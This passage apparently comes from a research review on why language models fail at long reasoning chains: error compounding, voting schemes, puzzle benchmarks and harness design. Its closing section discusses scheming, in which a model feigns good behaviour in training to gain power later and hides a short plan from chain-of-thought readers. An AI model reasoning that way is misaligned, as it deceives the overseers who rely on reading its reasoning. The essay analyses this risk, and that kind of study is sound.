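Rewarding only the answer also doesn't specify how long the chain should be. In *Beyond What Seems Necessary*, Xue, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study how much computation to allow a model during training. They find that raising the limit can keep improving performance on unfamiliar problems after performance on familiar ones has stopped rising. A developer who checks only familiar problems would therefore stop raising the limit too early.

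One of their explanations is that repetition restricts what a model can learn. In a small case of their theorem, the numbers 0 to 6 form a ring, where each number leads to the next and 6 leads back to 0. The training data show where every number except 6 leads. A model that can learn any table of answers may then map 6 to any number.

Suppose the model must now produce each answer by applying one rule eight times, with no supervision of the seven intermediate results. After eight applications of any rule on seven numbers, the result always lies on a loop of that rule. The training answers include every number from 1 to 6, so these all lie on loops, which leaves only 0 and 1 as possible answers for 6. If 6 led to 1, the numbers from 1 to 6 would form a loop on which eight applications move one place forward. A single application would then move some number of places $j$, where $8j$ leaves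 a remainder of 1 when divided by 6, which is impossible because $8j$ is even. So 6 must lead to 0, which is correct.

In this example, no rule could produce the correct ring with seven repetitions instead of eight. Xue and colleagues prove that, for suitably chosen ring sizes, almost all sufficiently large repetition counts leave only the correct answer. On a ring of 2,311 numbers, this holds for at least three quarters of such counts.

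The toy model can represent every possible rule and always finds one that fits the data perfectly, so it offers little evidence about how gradient descent would behave. The second explanation concerns training more directly. As the number of repetitions grows, regularization (a penalty on complex solutions) can make the model rely less on shortcuts that work only on familiar problems, though those shortcuts may remain available.

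Xue and colleagues also report two kinds of experiment. The first uses looped transformers, which run the same layers several times before answering. On a synthetic task, accuracy on familiar problems levelled off after a few loops, while accuracy on unfamiliar ones kept rising gradually. In the second, they trained language models on mathematics by reinforcement learning with different token limits. Accuracy on unfamiliar problems again kept improving with larger limits after accuracy on familiar ones had levelled off. These unfamiliar problems came from other topics in mathematics and were not chosen for needing longer solutions. The result is therefore evidence that training with longer chains helps a model transfer what it has learned to new kinds of problem, but not that the model can continue a procedure past the lengths it trained on.

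## How errors accumulate over long chains

A model can learn a procedure that is correct at every length and still fail on long chains, because it sometimes makes mistakes in carrying out the procedure and longer chains give it more chances to make them. A model that hasn't learned a correct procedure also scores badly on long problems, but for a different reason.

The two cases often produce different patterns of failure. The models that Zhao and colleagues trained on two-operation questions had learned the wrong rule, so they failed even on shorter chains. A model that knows the procedure but executes it unreliably gets nearly every individual step right, and its score falls gradually as the chain grows. It should also do better if a wrong intermediate result is corrected. Pushkin and Abbé (2026) note in *LEAD* that some models fail to write out every move of a long puzzle but can write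 a program that generates them all. This is weaker evidence that the models know the procedure, because a model may be able to state an algorithm in code without applying it correctly at each step.

### The compounding formula

Suppose that each step is wrong with probability $e$, whatever happens at the other steps, and that one wrong step ruins the answer. The probability of getting $n$ steps right is then

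$$P(n) = (1-e)^n.$$

Setting this to one half gives the 50% length, the number of steps at which the model succeeds half the time:

$$n_{1/2} = \frac{\ln(1/2)}{\ln(1-e)} \approx \frac{0.693}{e}.$$

The approximation holds for small $e$, where $\ln(1-e)$ is close to $-e$. More reliable answers require much shorter chains.

| Step error rate | Length at 50% success | Length at 80% success | Length at 99% success |
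|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 69 | 22 | 1 |
| 0.1% | 693 | 223 | 10 |
| 0.01% | 6,931 | 2,231 | 100 |

In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) point out that this formula, usually cited as bad news, also means that small gains in step accuracy can greatly increase the length of chain a model can complete. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% would barely show on a test made of short questions, yet it multiplies the 50% length by ten.

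Error correction can extend the length much further. Suppose the model attempts each step three times and keeps the majority answer. If the attempts fail independently, at least two of them are wrong with probability

$$3e^2(1-e) + e^3,$$

which is about 0.03% when $e$ is 1%. The 50% length rises from 69 steps to about 2,300, for three times the work. Starting from 0.1%, it rises from 693 to about 231,000. But if the three attempts always make the same mistakes, voting changes nothing.

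### LeCun's argument

In 2023 the machine-learning researcher Yann LeCun used the formula $(1-e)^n$ to argue that autoregressive models, which generate each token from the ones before it, are doomed. In his slides, as quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, $e$ is the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. If errors are independent, the formula gives the probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct. Training can reduce $e$, but for any fixed $e$ above zero, the probability still approaches zero as answers get longer.

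LeCun himself called the independence of errors a strong assumption in a 2024 interview, according to *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025). *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument* (Miranda, 2026) lists two more assumptions: the error rate is the same at every position, and the model never recovers from an error.

Independence matters less than it seems to. However the errors depend on one another, the rules of probability give

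$$P(n) = (1-e_1)(1-e_2)\cdots(1-e_n),$$

where $e_i$ is the probability that step $i$ is wrong given that all earlier steps were right. Exponential decay follows as long as these rates stay above some fixed positive value. Dependence between errors can prevent this by lowering the later rates. For example, suppose a model errs on 2% of steps in half of its problems and never errs in the other half. Its average error rate starts at 1%, but its success rate never falls below 50%, because the attempts that are still correct after many steps are mostly the easy problems.

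The argument therefore depends mainly on the error rate not falling too quickly along the chain. If it falls fast enough, the probability that the whole chain is correct levels off instead of decaying toward zero. For example, if the error rate at step $i$ is 1% divided by $i^2$, a chain of any length is fully correct about 98% of the time.

Recovery matters when a task depends on the final result and not on every step. Miranda proposes a model with two states, on track and off track, and some chance of returning. If a language model goes off track with probability 1% per step and returns with probability 10%, its chance of being on track levels off at about 91% as the chain grows. LeCun's definition of $e$ already allows for some recovery, since an answer that contains a mistake and then corrects it may stay within the set of correct answers. A language model that is good at correcting itself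 therefore has a smaller $e$. Miranda suggests testing which formula better fits the success rates of a language model paired with a program that checks its work, but has not published results.

### A few tokens that matter

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, argue that a single error rate for all tokens is the wrong starting point. Most tokens follow from grammar or from what the text has already established. Only a few, such as factual claims and logical connectives, depend on distant context. If $k$ of the $n$ tokens are of this second kind, then

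$$P(\text{correct}) \approx (1-e_{\text{key}})^k\,(1-e_{\text{non}})^{n-k},$$

where $e_{\text{key}}$ is the error rate on the key tokens and $e_{\text{non}}$ the rate on the others, which they expect to approach zero as context accumulates. They also suppose that $k$ grows more slowly than $n$. If $k$ is the square root of $n$, a text of 10,000 tokens has 100 key tokens. With an error rate of 1% on those and none on the rest, it is fully correct 37% of the time, whereas a uniform rate of 1% would make success practically impossible. If $k$ stops growing altogether, reliability no longer depends on length.

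The evidence that $k$ grows slowly is thin. In one measurement that Arbuzov and colleagues cite, about 9% of the tokens in natural text depended strongly on distant context. But if the share stays at 9% in longer texts, $k$ grows in proportion to $n$ and the decay is still exponential, with a 50% length about eleven times greater. They describe their work as a synthesis and acknowledge that nobody has measured $k$ and both error rates on the same benchmark.

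Uniform compounding can explain why voting on whole answers raised accuracy on a set of school mathematics problems by 17.9 percentage points, although they also cite this gain as something it can't explain. If 40% of the sampled solutions are right and the wrong ones give many different answers, the most common answer is right even when each solution's chance of being right is $(1-e)^n$.

The two-rate model is more plausible for an essay than for an algorithm. Many words in an essay could change without making it wrong, but every step in a running parity or a list of swaps affects the result, so $k$ must grow with $n$.

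### A theorem in favour of exponential decay

Liao (2026), in *Intrinsic Stability Limits of Autoregressive Reasoning*, takes the opposite side and argues that reasoning along a single path must decay exponentially. Let $G$ be a conclusion that is either true or false, and let $Z_t$ be the model's internal state after $t$ steps. The decision advantage $\rho_t$ measures how well an ideal observer who sees only $Z_t$ could tell which it is, from 0 for a pure guess to 1 for certainty. Liao assumes that every step makes the two cases harder to tell apart by at least a constant factor $\eta$, which is less than 1. It follows directly that

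$$\rho_L \le \rho_0\,\eta^L.$$

If the observer starts out certain and each step loses 1% of the remaining advantage, the advantage falls below 0.1 after about 230 steps. Liao concludes that long reasoning must consist of short segments, with something between them that restores a clean state.

The theorem covers only a single path with no backtracking, resets or outside checks. Its main weakness is the factor $\eta$, which Liao assumes rather than derives from how transformers work. The assumption looks wrong for a chain of thought that fits in the context window. Each step adds a token and leaves the question and all earlier steps in place, so an ideal observer of the text loses no information. The theorem might describe cases where a real model fails to use what is in its context or the text outgrows the window, but someone would first have to measure $\eta$ in those cases.

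In Liao's experiments, two language models, Gemma 3 4B and GPT-4o, explored rooms in a text-based game. They covered more ground and went back and forth less when software periodically reset the path and removed repeated moves. The results are evidence that resets and pruning together help a model escape loops, but they provide little evidence about how quickly reasoning decays.

### A running sum with the plan supplied

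Sinha and colleagues measured how the error rate changes along a chain. They gave the model the plan and all the knowledge it needed, so that any failure would be one of execution. The prompt contains the knowledge, a dictionary that assigns a number between −99 and 99 to each of 100 common five-letter words. The plan is given one word per turn, and the model looks up the word's number, adds it to the running total and reports the new total. The earlier totals stay in the conversation and work much like a scratchpad.

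The first tests used seven models from the Qwen3 and Gemma3 families, with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning first. All but the two smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but even the best, Qwen3-32B, had a 50% chance of making a mistake within 15 turns. A model with a constant error rate of 1% would take 69 turns to reach the same chance. Larger models lasted more turns than smaller ones, although the first turn was already easy for most of them.

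The models' accuracy on a single turn also fell as the conversation went on. Sinha and colleagues count a turn as correct if the model adds the right number to its previous total, even if that total was already wrong, so the decline can't come from old mistakes carrying over into the sum. The individual operations aren't hard for the models, which stayed nearly perfect over long conversations when the researchers tested lookup and addition separately, with no total to maintain.

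### Errors that lead to more errors

The decline may occur because a longer conversation makes the right information harder to find, or because the model's earlier mistakes in the context lead it to make more. To separate these explanations, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with a history containing a chosen share of errors, then measured its accuracy at turn 100.

Both explanations were partly right. When the history contained no errors, accuracy at turn 100 was still lower than at the start, but this loss shrank as models got larger. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, Kimi K2, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3-235B, were nearly perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. As the share of errors in the history rose, accuracy fell further, even in the largest models. Sinha and colleagues call this self-conditioning. They suggest that it comes from training models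 to predict likely text, since a conversation full of wrong totals is likely to continue with another wrong total.

Some defenders of LeCun's conclusion make a similar point without the formula. *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”* quotes one who argues that each sampled token takes the text slightly further from the human writing the model trained on. This drift need not cause errors, since text can be unlike the training data and still be true. With self-conditioning, the drift does cause errors, and the error rate per step rises along the chain. For models that self-condition, $(1-e)^n$ overestimates the chance of a correct chain if $e$ is the error rate of the first few steps.

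The effect disappeared when the Qwen3 models ran in their thinking mode, in which they write a long chain of thought before each answer, as reinforcement learning trained them to do. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer in the history was wrong. The training may have led them to produce the right answer instead of a likely continuation, or they may start afresh each turn because their software deletes the reasoning from earlier turns. Their reasoning did not refer back to the earlier answers. Asking Gemma3 models to think step by step did not remove the effect, although that test is less reliable because the researchers had to generate the earlier reasoning artificially.

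Other remedies had mixed results:

- Showing Gemma3 12B only the most recent turns helped considerably. This works because the latest total is all that the model needs from the past, as in the inductive scratchpads of Abbe and colleagues.
- Asking the models to recheck their previous total helped the Gemma3 models at first, but the extra text filled their context windows sooner. The Qwen3 thinking models gained almost nothing and sometimes made mistakes in the recheck itself.
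- A majority vote over several direct answers from Gemma3 12B brought only a small gain, far from the thirtyfold increase that the formula promises for independent errors at 1%.

A running sum is much simpler than most real work. Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in other researchers' records of failed runs by agents, which are models that take actions in an environment. They judged that about 20% of the failures on GAIA, a test of general assistants, resembled self-conditioning, as did 33% on a simulated web shop and 48% on household tasks in a text world. These figures depend on their reading of the records, and they had no controlled history for comparison.

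### Steps within one turn

Sinha and colleagues then gave the models many words in a single turn and searched for the largest number of words the models could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without any written reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 managed no more than six. The leading reasoning models of 2025 did far better. The last column below shows the constant error rate per word that would produce each result.

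| Model | Words added in one turn at 80% accuracy | Implied error rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

The implied rates count only mistakes that reach the final answer, so they already account for any self-correction. The samples are also small, because cost limited the researchers to 20 to 50 runs for each of these models.

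Adding a list of numbers is in TC0, so a transformer could in principle learn to do it in one forward pass. Sinha and colleagues therefore repeated the test with products of two-by-two matrices, a problem that complexity theorists believe lies outside TC0. The models could not multiply even two matrices without written reasoning, but could compute much longer products with it.

### A million moves without an error

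In the Towers of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg and never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. A model that gets 0.1% of moves wrong would make about a thousand mistakes. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, completed the puzzle with GPT-4.1 mini, a small model that does no extended reasoning.

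The MAKER system makes a separate call to the model for every move. Each call contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, and the model returns the next move and the resulting position. Software passes the new move and position to the next call and discards everything else, so mistakes can't accumulate in the context.

The system repeats each call until one answer leads every other by $k$ votes. Suppose the right answer has probability $p$ and a single wrong answer has the rest, which is the worst case for voting. The right answer then wins with probability

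$$\frac{p^k}{p^k + (1-p)^k}.$$

With an error rate of 0.1% and a lead of three votes, the wrong answer wins about once in a billion steps, and the chance of any error in the whole solution is about 0.1%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so a puzzle twice as long takes only slightly more than twice as much computation.

Voting works this well only because each call covers one move. If a call covered 500 moves with a 1% error rate per move, fewer than 1% of responses would be correct on every move, so the system would rarely have correct responses to count. Meyerson and colleagues show that the expected cost grows exponentially with the number of moves per call.

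Voting also depends on errors not repeating. In a trial on 10,000 random positions, GPT-4.1 mini never failed twice on the same one. In the full run, however, one move took 18 rounds of voting. Responses longer than about 700 tokens were wrong roughly 10% of the time, so the system discarded anything over 750 tokens or in the wrong format. Under more lenient rules, the first two votes were both wrong more often than they would be if errors were independent.

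Meyerson and colleagues did a large part of the work themselves. They put the strategy into every prompt, decided what counts as a step and what information to pass on, and chose the voting margin and the rules for discarding responses. They estimated the error rate beforehand on positions whose correct moves they already knew. Language models often suggest the same strategy themselves, and Meyerson and colleagues state that they tested execution, not insight. The result therefore shows that an unreliable model can carry out a very long procedure inside a program built for the purpose, but a model writing one continuous chain of thought has no such program.

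### When voting fails

Pushkin and Abbé tested the same approach on a second puzzle, Checkers Jumping. A row of $n$ red checkers faces a row of $n$ blue ones with one empty cell between them, and the two sides must change places by sliding and jumping. The solution takes $(n+1)^2 - 1$ moves. As in the Hanoi experiment, the prompt includes the optimal strategy, and each call handles one move.

Separate calls usually work better than writing the whole solution at once, but they have a weakness that Pushkin and Abbé call the no-recovery bottleneck. Each call starts from the current position as if it were correct, so if an earlier call got that position wrong, no later call has the information needed to detect the error.

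How much accumulating errors matter depends on how they are distributed across steps. On the Towers of Hanoi with up to 12 disks, OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini had an error rate of at most 8% on any move, which voting can easily repair. On Checkers Jumping, it was almost always right on most moves but wrong more than half the time on a few. Voting makes errors on those few moves more likely. If the right answer has a 40% probability and one wrong answer has the other 60%, requiring a lead of three votes reduces the chance of choosing the right one to 23%.

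Their method, also called LEAD, first prompts the model for the next move several times. If the answers agree, it accepts that move. If they differ, it prompts the model to write out eight moves at a time, starting from the current position and from the one before it. It keeps only the sequences that match the move already made, then takes a vote on the next move. A move that the model gets wrong when it comes first in a sequence is sometimes easier when the model starts from an earlier position. The table shows how often o4-mini solved the whole puzzle.

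| Method | 11 per side (143 moves) | 12 per side (168 moves) | 13 per side (195 moves) |
|---|---|---|---|
| One call per move | 14% | 0% | 0% |
| One call per move, with voting | 76% | 16% | 0% |
| LEAD | 100% | 56% | 76% |

The gain requires many more tokens. At 13 checkers per side, LEAD used about 7 million per attempt, compared with 1.5 million for voting alone. The gain also depends on some disagreement among the initial answers. With GPT-5.2 and 17 checkers per side, these answers agreed on a wrong move so often that Pushkin and Abbé had to increase the number of initial answers from 17 to 70.

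The difficult moves differed between models, so using several models might work better than calling one repeatedly. Most of o4-mini's errors occurred when it updated the board after choosing the right move, typically by dropping one checker from a long block of the same colour. Pushkin and Abbé compare this to transformers' difficulty copying long runs of identical symbols, which Zhou and colleagues had found in small models. Every disk in the Hanoi puzzle has its own number, which makes its position easier to copy. Pushkin and Abbé suggest numbering the checkers too, much like the signposts of Kraus and colleagues, but have not yet tried it. If they are right about the cause, some errors that look like careless execution come from a missing algorithm, because the model never learned a way of copying that works for long blocks.

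## How much failure remains in current reasoning models

Reasoning models learn, mostly by reinforcement learning, to write a long chain of thought before answering. Their training data are mostly unpublished, so outside researchers often can't tell whether a long problem is new to a model. Solutions to the Towers of Hanoi, for example, are common on the web, and a model may also have practised large versions of the puzzle during reinforcement learning.

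Researchers can still enlarge a puzzle while keeping its rules the same and see where a model starts to fail. A failure shows that the model is unreliable at that size, but not that it never trained on puzzles that large. A success doesn't show that the model extrapolated, because it may have seen that size in training. Researchers can test length generalization in the strict sense only when they control at least the last stage of training.

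### Four puzzles of increasing size

The best-known experiment of this kind is in *The Illusion of Thinking* (Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which used four puzzles: Towers of Hanoi, Checkers Jumping, River Crossing and Blocks World. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be near another actor's agent unless the actor's own agent is there too. In Blocks World, the model rearranges stacks of blocks into a given order. A simulator checked every move, and a single wrong move counted as failure.

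The main comparisons were between Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without its thinking mode, and between DeepSeek-R1 and DeepSeek-V3, which does no extended reasoning. On the smallest puzzles, the models without extended reasoning did as well or better and used fewer tokens. Reasoning helped on medium puzzles, but on large ones every model's accuracy fell to nearly zero. Close to that point, the reasoning models began to write shorter chains of thought, even though most of their runs were well below the 64,000-token limit.

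The number of moves did not predict which puzzles were hard. Claude 3.7 Sonnet almost always solved the Towers of Hanoi with five disks, which takes 31 moves, but it failed River Crossing with three pairs, which takes 11. Shojaee and colleagues suggest that the models had seen few large River Crossing problems because these are rare on the web.

Giving the models an algorithm in the prompt did not help. Shojaee and colleagues conclude that the models have trouble executing steps as well as finding them. This is more convincing for the Towers of Hanoi than for the checkers puzzle, where the supplied algorithm tries every possible move and backs up when it gets stuck, so a model that follows it still has to do a long search. But the Hanoi algorithm is recursive, so the model has to keep track of many nested calls. Meyerson and colleagues, whose system completed a million moves without an error,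 used a strategy that needs only the previous move and the current position.

### Output limits and impossible puzzles

Lawsen (2025) found a clear mistake in the River Crossing test and described it in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply credited mostly to Claude Opus. With a boat that holds three people, the puzzle has no solution for six or more pairs, yet models got a zero for failing to solve it. Shojaee and colleagues have since dropped those cases, but they point out that their models had mostly failed from three pairs on, and the three-pair puzzle can be solved.

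Lawsen also argued that the models ran out of room for their answers or stopped early to save space. Some Hanoi transcripts end with the model saying that the pattern continues and that it will stop there to keep the answer short. An early draft of the reply assumed that models had to print the full list of moves at every step, which would have limited them to six or seven disks, close to the observed collapse. Lawsen later corrected this assumption. At about 10 tokens per move, a single list fits within 64,000 tokens for up to 12 disks.

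The table sets that estimate beside the first mistakes that Shojaee and colleagues recorded.

| Disks | Moves in the shortest solution | Tokens to list them | First mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 31 | 310 | Almost none |
| 8 | 255 | 2,550 | Around move 40 to 50 |
| 10 | 1,023 | 10,230 | Around move 100 |
| 12 | 4,095 | 40,950 | Sometimes before move 50 |

Lack of space can't explain a wrong move this early in the list. Shojaee and colleagues also tested whether the models failed because they choose each token partly at random, since a long list gives many chances for an unlucky choice. With the randomness switched off, DeepSeek-R1 did slightly worse. It solved none of the eight-disk puzzles, down from 18% with the randomness on.

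A constant error rate per move doesn't fit the results either. If a model solves five disks 95% of the time, the same error rate would let it solve eight disks about 66% of the time, because $0.95^{255/31} \approx 0.66$, but the actual figure was close to zero. The early mistakes with 12 disks are even harder to explain this way, because the shortest solution for 12 disks begins with the whole solution for 10. Claude 3.7 Sonnet sometimes got moves wrong with 12 disks that it had got right with 10. Anil and colleagues saw the same pattern in parity.

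### A rerun with a newer model

Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, repeated two of the puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro. To keep each answer short, they asked for the Hanoi solution a few moves at a time, starting each request from the position the model had reached. The model still began to fail at around eight disks, so output limits were at most part of the problem. When two copies of the model took turns and discussed the puzzle, they struggled with four or more disks. They made few illegal moves but often went back and forth without getting closer to a solution.

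Results on River Crossing changed greatly once Dellibarda Varela and colleagues removed the impossible cases. Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with the three-pair problem that earlier models had failed. It also reliably solved problems with 100 pairs when the boat held four people. With that boat, one pair can take each of the other pairs across in turn. This takes 197 crossings for 100 pairs, but every round trip is the same. The hardest problems had only four or five pairs and a boat for three. No repeating routine can exist for that boat, because it would also solve the six-pair problem, which is impossible.

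Both sides of the dispute were therefore partly right. The collapse on the Towers of Hanoi was real, but one of the other results came largely from a badly chosen test and from models that a newer one soon outperformed. The rerun had only 10 trials per configuration. All the models in the dispute date from 2025 or earlier and are well behind those of late 2026, so eight disks is not a reliable estimate of the current limit. Newer models still make errors of this kind, as GPT-5.2 did when Pushkin and Abbé tested it on the checkers puzzle.

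### Plain chains of 128 steps

More recent evidence on length alone seems much more favourable. *The Logic Chain Breaking Point* (Islam, Ameen and Hamid, 2026) tested 16 open models with up to 27 billion parameters. Each problem lists rules such as "if A then B" and "if B then C", with random strings in place of the letters, and states that the first item in the chain is true. The model must answer whether the last item is true, false or indeterminate. On chains of 128 steps, 14 of the 16 models were right at least 95% of the time.

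The result is weaker than it looks because the correct answer to every question was "true". Seven of the models were tuned to answer directly and could write no more than 128 tokens, too few to spell out 128 steps, yet all seven scored 100%. When Islam and colleagues added a premise that contradicted the chain, these models usually still answered "true" and scored close to zero. A model that always answered "true" would have had nearly the same scores without following any chain.

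The other nine were reasoning models with room to write out their steps. Seven scored at least 95% on the long chains, although one of these had only three valid trials. The other two scored 85% and 70%. The best evidence comes from gpt-oss:20b, an open model from OpenAI, which answered all 18 of its valid long-chain questions correctly and recognized 29 of 40 contradictions. A fixed preference for one answer could not produce both scores. A reasoning model can therefore probably follow a simple chain of this length, but measuring how reliably would require questions whose answer is "false" or "indeterminate".

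Irrelevant rules lowered accuracy for some models. When a chain of only four steps was placed among 128 unrelated rules, three small models fell to 80%, while several others stayed at 100%. One 14-billion-parameter reasoning model fell to 65% with 64 unrelated rules.

Contradictions caused by far the lowest scores, even though these chains had only five steps. The intended answer was "indeterminate", and no model scored above 73%. But the prompt did not tell the models to give that answer when premises conflict. In classical logic, contradictory premises imply every conclusion, so answering "true" is not simply a mistake. The scores measure how often a model answers "indeterminate", which is only loosely related to whether it noticed the conflict.

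### Replacing written steps with a program

A model that can run code can write a short program for a long procedure and have an interpreter execute it, instead of working through every step in its chain of thought. A loop that runs a million times takes no more code than one that runs ten times, and the interpreter almost never makes a mistake, so errors stop compounding along the chain. The program can still be wrong, or solve a different problem from the one in the question.

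Lawsen asked several models for a program that prints the solution to the Towers of Hanoi with 15 disks. They nearly always succeeded, in under 5,000 tokens, although the full solution has 32,767 moves. Lawsen acknowledges that the number of trials was small. The program is also a standard textbook exercise, so the models may have recalled it. Shojaee and colleagues left out tools because they wanted to measure whether a model can carry out logical steps itself, which can't be judged from a memorized program.

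Their experiment measures a limit of the network alone, while Lawsen's measures what the network can do with a tool. Testing with a tool is usually the better way to learn what a deployed model can accomplish, since many deployed models can run code, but finding out whether the weights contain an algorithm requires testing the network without one.

Tools help less when the model has trouble describing the problem. In *SokoBench*, Monti et al. (2026) gave reasoning models software that checks and solves planning problems written in a formal language, but results improved only modestly. Monti et al. suspect that the models struggle to count characters and track simple states over a long stretch. If a model makes such errors while translating the puzzle into the formal language, the solver can't repair them, because it works only from the translation.

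### A theorem about networks and agents

Qiao, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *On the Turing Completeness of Transformers and Agents*, prove that the difference between network and system is fundamental when inputs can be arbitrarily long. A single transformer with fixed weights and fixed numerical precision can't correctly evaluate arithmetic expressions of every length, even with a chain of thought. They point out that many earlier proofs that transformers can compute anything cover inputs only up to some chosen length and use a different transformer for each length.

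Unlimited precision doesn't fully remove the problem. Fixed weights limit how strongly attention can favour one token over the others, so each token's influence shrinks as the text grows. For a transformer with $L$ layers and an input of $n$ tokens, changing one token before the last changes the output by at most

$$C\,\frac{(\ln n)^{L-1}}{n},$$

where $C$ depends only on the transformer. With two layers, going from a thousand tokens to a million lowers this bound by a factor of 500.

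Suppose the token a model chooses must always score higher than every other token by some fixed margin. Once the input is long enough, changing one digit can't change the next token. The original and changed problems then lead to the same first step, the same second step, and so on to the same answer. But in arithmetic, changing one digit usually changes the correct answer. A transformer can avoid this failure only if its margins shrink as the input grows, which raises the risk of error if it picks tokens partly at random.

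An agent avoids both limits. Qiao and colleagues define an agent as a loop in which fixed-precision transformers choose and carry out each action, using simple tools and an external memory. For any computation a Turing machine can perform, some agent of this kind performs it on inputs of every length. The theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that training finds them. The negative results are also asymptotic, so they don't establish the length at which a real model would fail, and that length may be far beyond the model's context window.

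### Training a model inside a harness

A harness is the software around a model that controls what text the model sees at each call and what actions it can take. Most harnesses add every action and result to one growing record and show the model all of it, so a longer task gives the model an unfamiliar kind of input. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, tested whether a different design lets a model generalize to longer tasks.

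In their preferred design, the Recursive Language Model, the input stays in a file outside the model's context. The model writes code to examine it, and the code can call further copies of the model on small pieces. For example, if the task is to label thousands of short texts and combine the labels, the program sends the texts to the copies in small batches and combines the labels in code. If the input becomes eight times as long, the program makes about eight times as many calls, but each call still looks like those in training. The formats of Xiao and Liu also limit how much text each step uses.

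In one study, researchers trained Qwen3-30B-A3B-Instruct-2507, an open model, by reinforcement learning on short versions of six tasks and tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long. Because they chose the training tasks, they knew how much longer the test tasks were than those used in this last stage of training. Without the Recursive Language Model harness, the model often learned the short versions faster and better than with it, but improved much less on the long ones. With the harness, its scores on long tasks closely followed its scores on short ones.

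The model also generalized well with a simpler harness, which let it run code but not call copies of itself, on tasks that a program could do entirely, such as following links through a graph. It had more trouble when each piece of the input required some judgment about meaning. With a third harness, modelled on ordinary coding agents, the model could call copies of itself but often learned habits that only worked on short inputs, such as reading a fixed part of the data and writing out long lists by hand. A harness can therefore make a general procedure easier to learn, but the model may still learn a procedure that fails on longer inputs.

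The learned procedures also transferred to other subjects when the structure stayed the same. For example, a model that had learned to search a collection for texts in a similar writing style got better at searching a collection of mathematics problems.

Transfer to tasks with a different structure was weak. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab tested the trained models on eight harder benchmarks that require long inputs. Training on the short tasks raised the average score of the stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, from 46.1 to only 48.5, and slightly lowered its score on three of the eight. To get a larger gain, they had Claude Opus 5.5 study separate examples from each benchmark, work out a suitable way to divide the task, and design artificial training tasks that could be solved the same way. The resulting model, RLM-27B, averaged 58.5. The decomposition again came from outside the trained model,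 as the steps of a scratchpad do, but this time another model supplied it. On one benchmark, which involves finding texts that match in subtle ways, RLM-27B still scored only 15.2.

### Four solvable tasks in a row

In one experiment, Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab directly measured how well a model combines things it can already do. They selected 87 tasks that RLM-27B solved 97.5% of the time and combined them into sequences of four. The model received the next task only after solving the current one, with at most two attempts at each. It completed 55.2% of the sequences, but would have completed at least 90% if its success rate on each task had stayed at 97.5%.

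Selection may explain part of this gap, because tasks that a model happened to solve in earlier runs look easier than they are. But for selection to explain the whole gap, the true success rate per task would have to be about 86%, even if the second attempts never helped. The more likely cause is that the model had trained on single tasks and now had to work through several in one growing record.

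They next had the model solve one task and then call a new copy of the whole harness for the rest, so that each task would start fresh. The table shows how often the models completed all four tasks.

| Method | Qwen3.8-27B | RLM-27B |
|---|---|---|
| All four tasks in one record | 19.3% | 55.2% |
| With a hint to hand over the remaining tasks | 12.4% | 47.2% |
| After training on examples of handing over | 9.9% | 77.5% |

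The hint alone made both models worse. Training on artificial examples of the handover helped only RLM-27B, which could already solve the individual tasks. After this training, the model still failed on more than a fifth of the sequences. Dividing up the work had removed much of the difficulty caused by the growing record, but the model had to learn when to divide it and what to pass on.

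## The argument from learning hardness, premise by premise

Some people who study the risks of advanced AI worry about scheming, in which a model behaves well during training because good behaviour will help it gain power later. Some of their critics reply that gradient descent could not have taught a network to do this. Their reasoning is a learning-hardness argument:

1. The dangerous behaviour requires a certain computation.
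2. Gradient descent can't learn that computation with a feasible amount of data and time.
3. So the trained model doesn't have the behaviour.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and parity over a hidden subset is a proven example of a computation that ordinary training can't find. But written steps make the task learnable, so applying the second premise to a model with a chain of thought requires narrowing the argument to either hidden reasoning or long, unfamiliar reasoning.

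Developers can read a chain of thought, so a scheming model would have to work out its plan inside a forward pass, without the help of written steps. Even models trained on written steps tend to fail on much longer chains and new combinations, and a plan to escape human control might need both. The strongest version of the argument that survives is that a model could hide only a short plan. It would have to write down a longer one, and the plan would have to work far outside the training range.

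### Deception and long multiplication

An exchange on an AI safety forum about hidden reasoning began with the suggestion that a scheming model wouldn't need to work out its strategy every time. Once training had reinforced the conclusion, the model would retain it, which would spread the computation for that reasoning over a long training period.

A sceptic found this implausible for language models. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, but multiplying longer numbers takes more additions, so it can't multiply numbers of every length in one forward pass. The sceptic suggested asking GPT-4 to multiply two five-digit numbers without a calculator. Multiplication also helps directly with predicting text, so training rewards it more than it rewards deception. It would be strange if a forward pass that can't multiply could work out that users will trust a model that seems good, that their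 trust will later let it seize power, and that it should therefore predict a particular next word.

The defender replied that this deceptive reasoning takes only about six steps. Multiplying two five-digit numbers by the school method takes 25 single-digit products before any addition. The defender thought GPT-4 could probably already do six-step reasoning in one pass, for example when predicting a conversation in which one person deceives another. Otherwise it would be hard to explain how models write convincing lies for a character without first writing out the character's reasoning.

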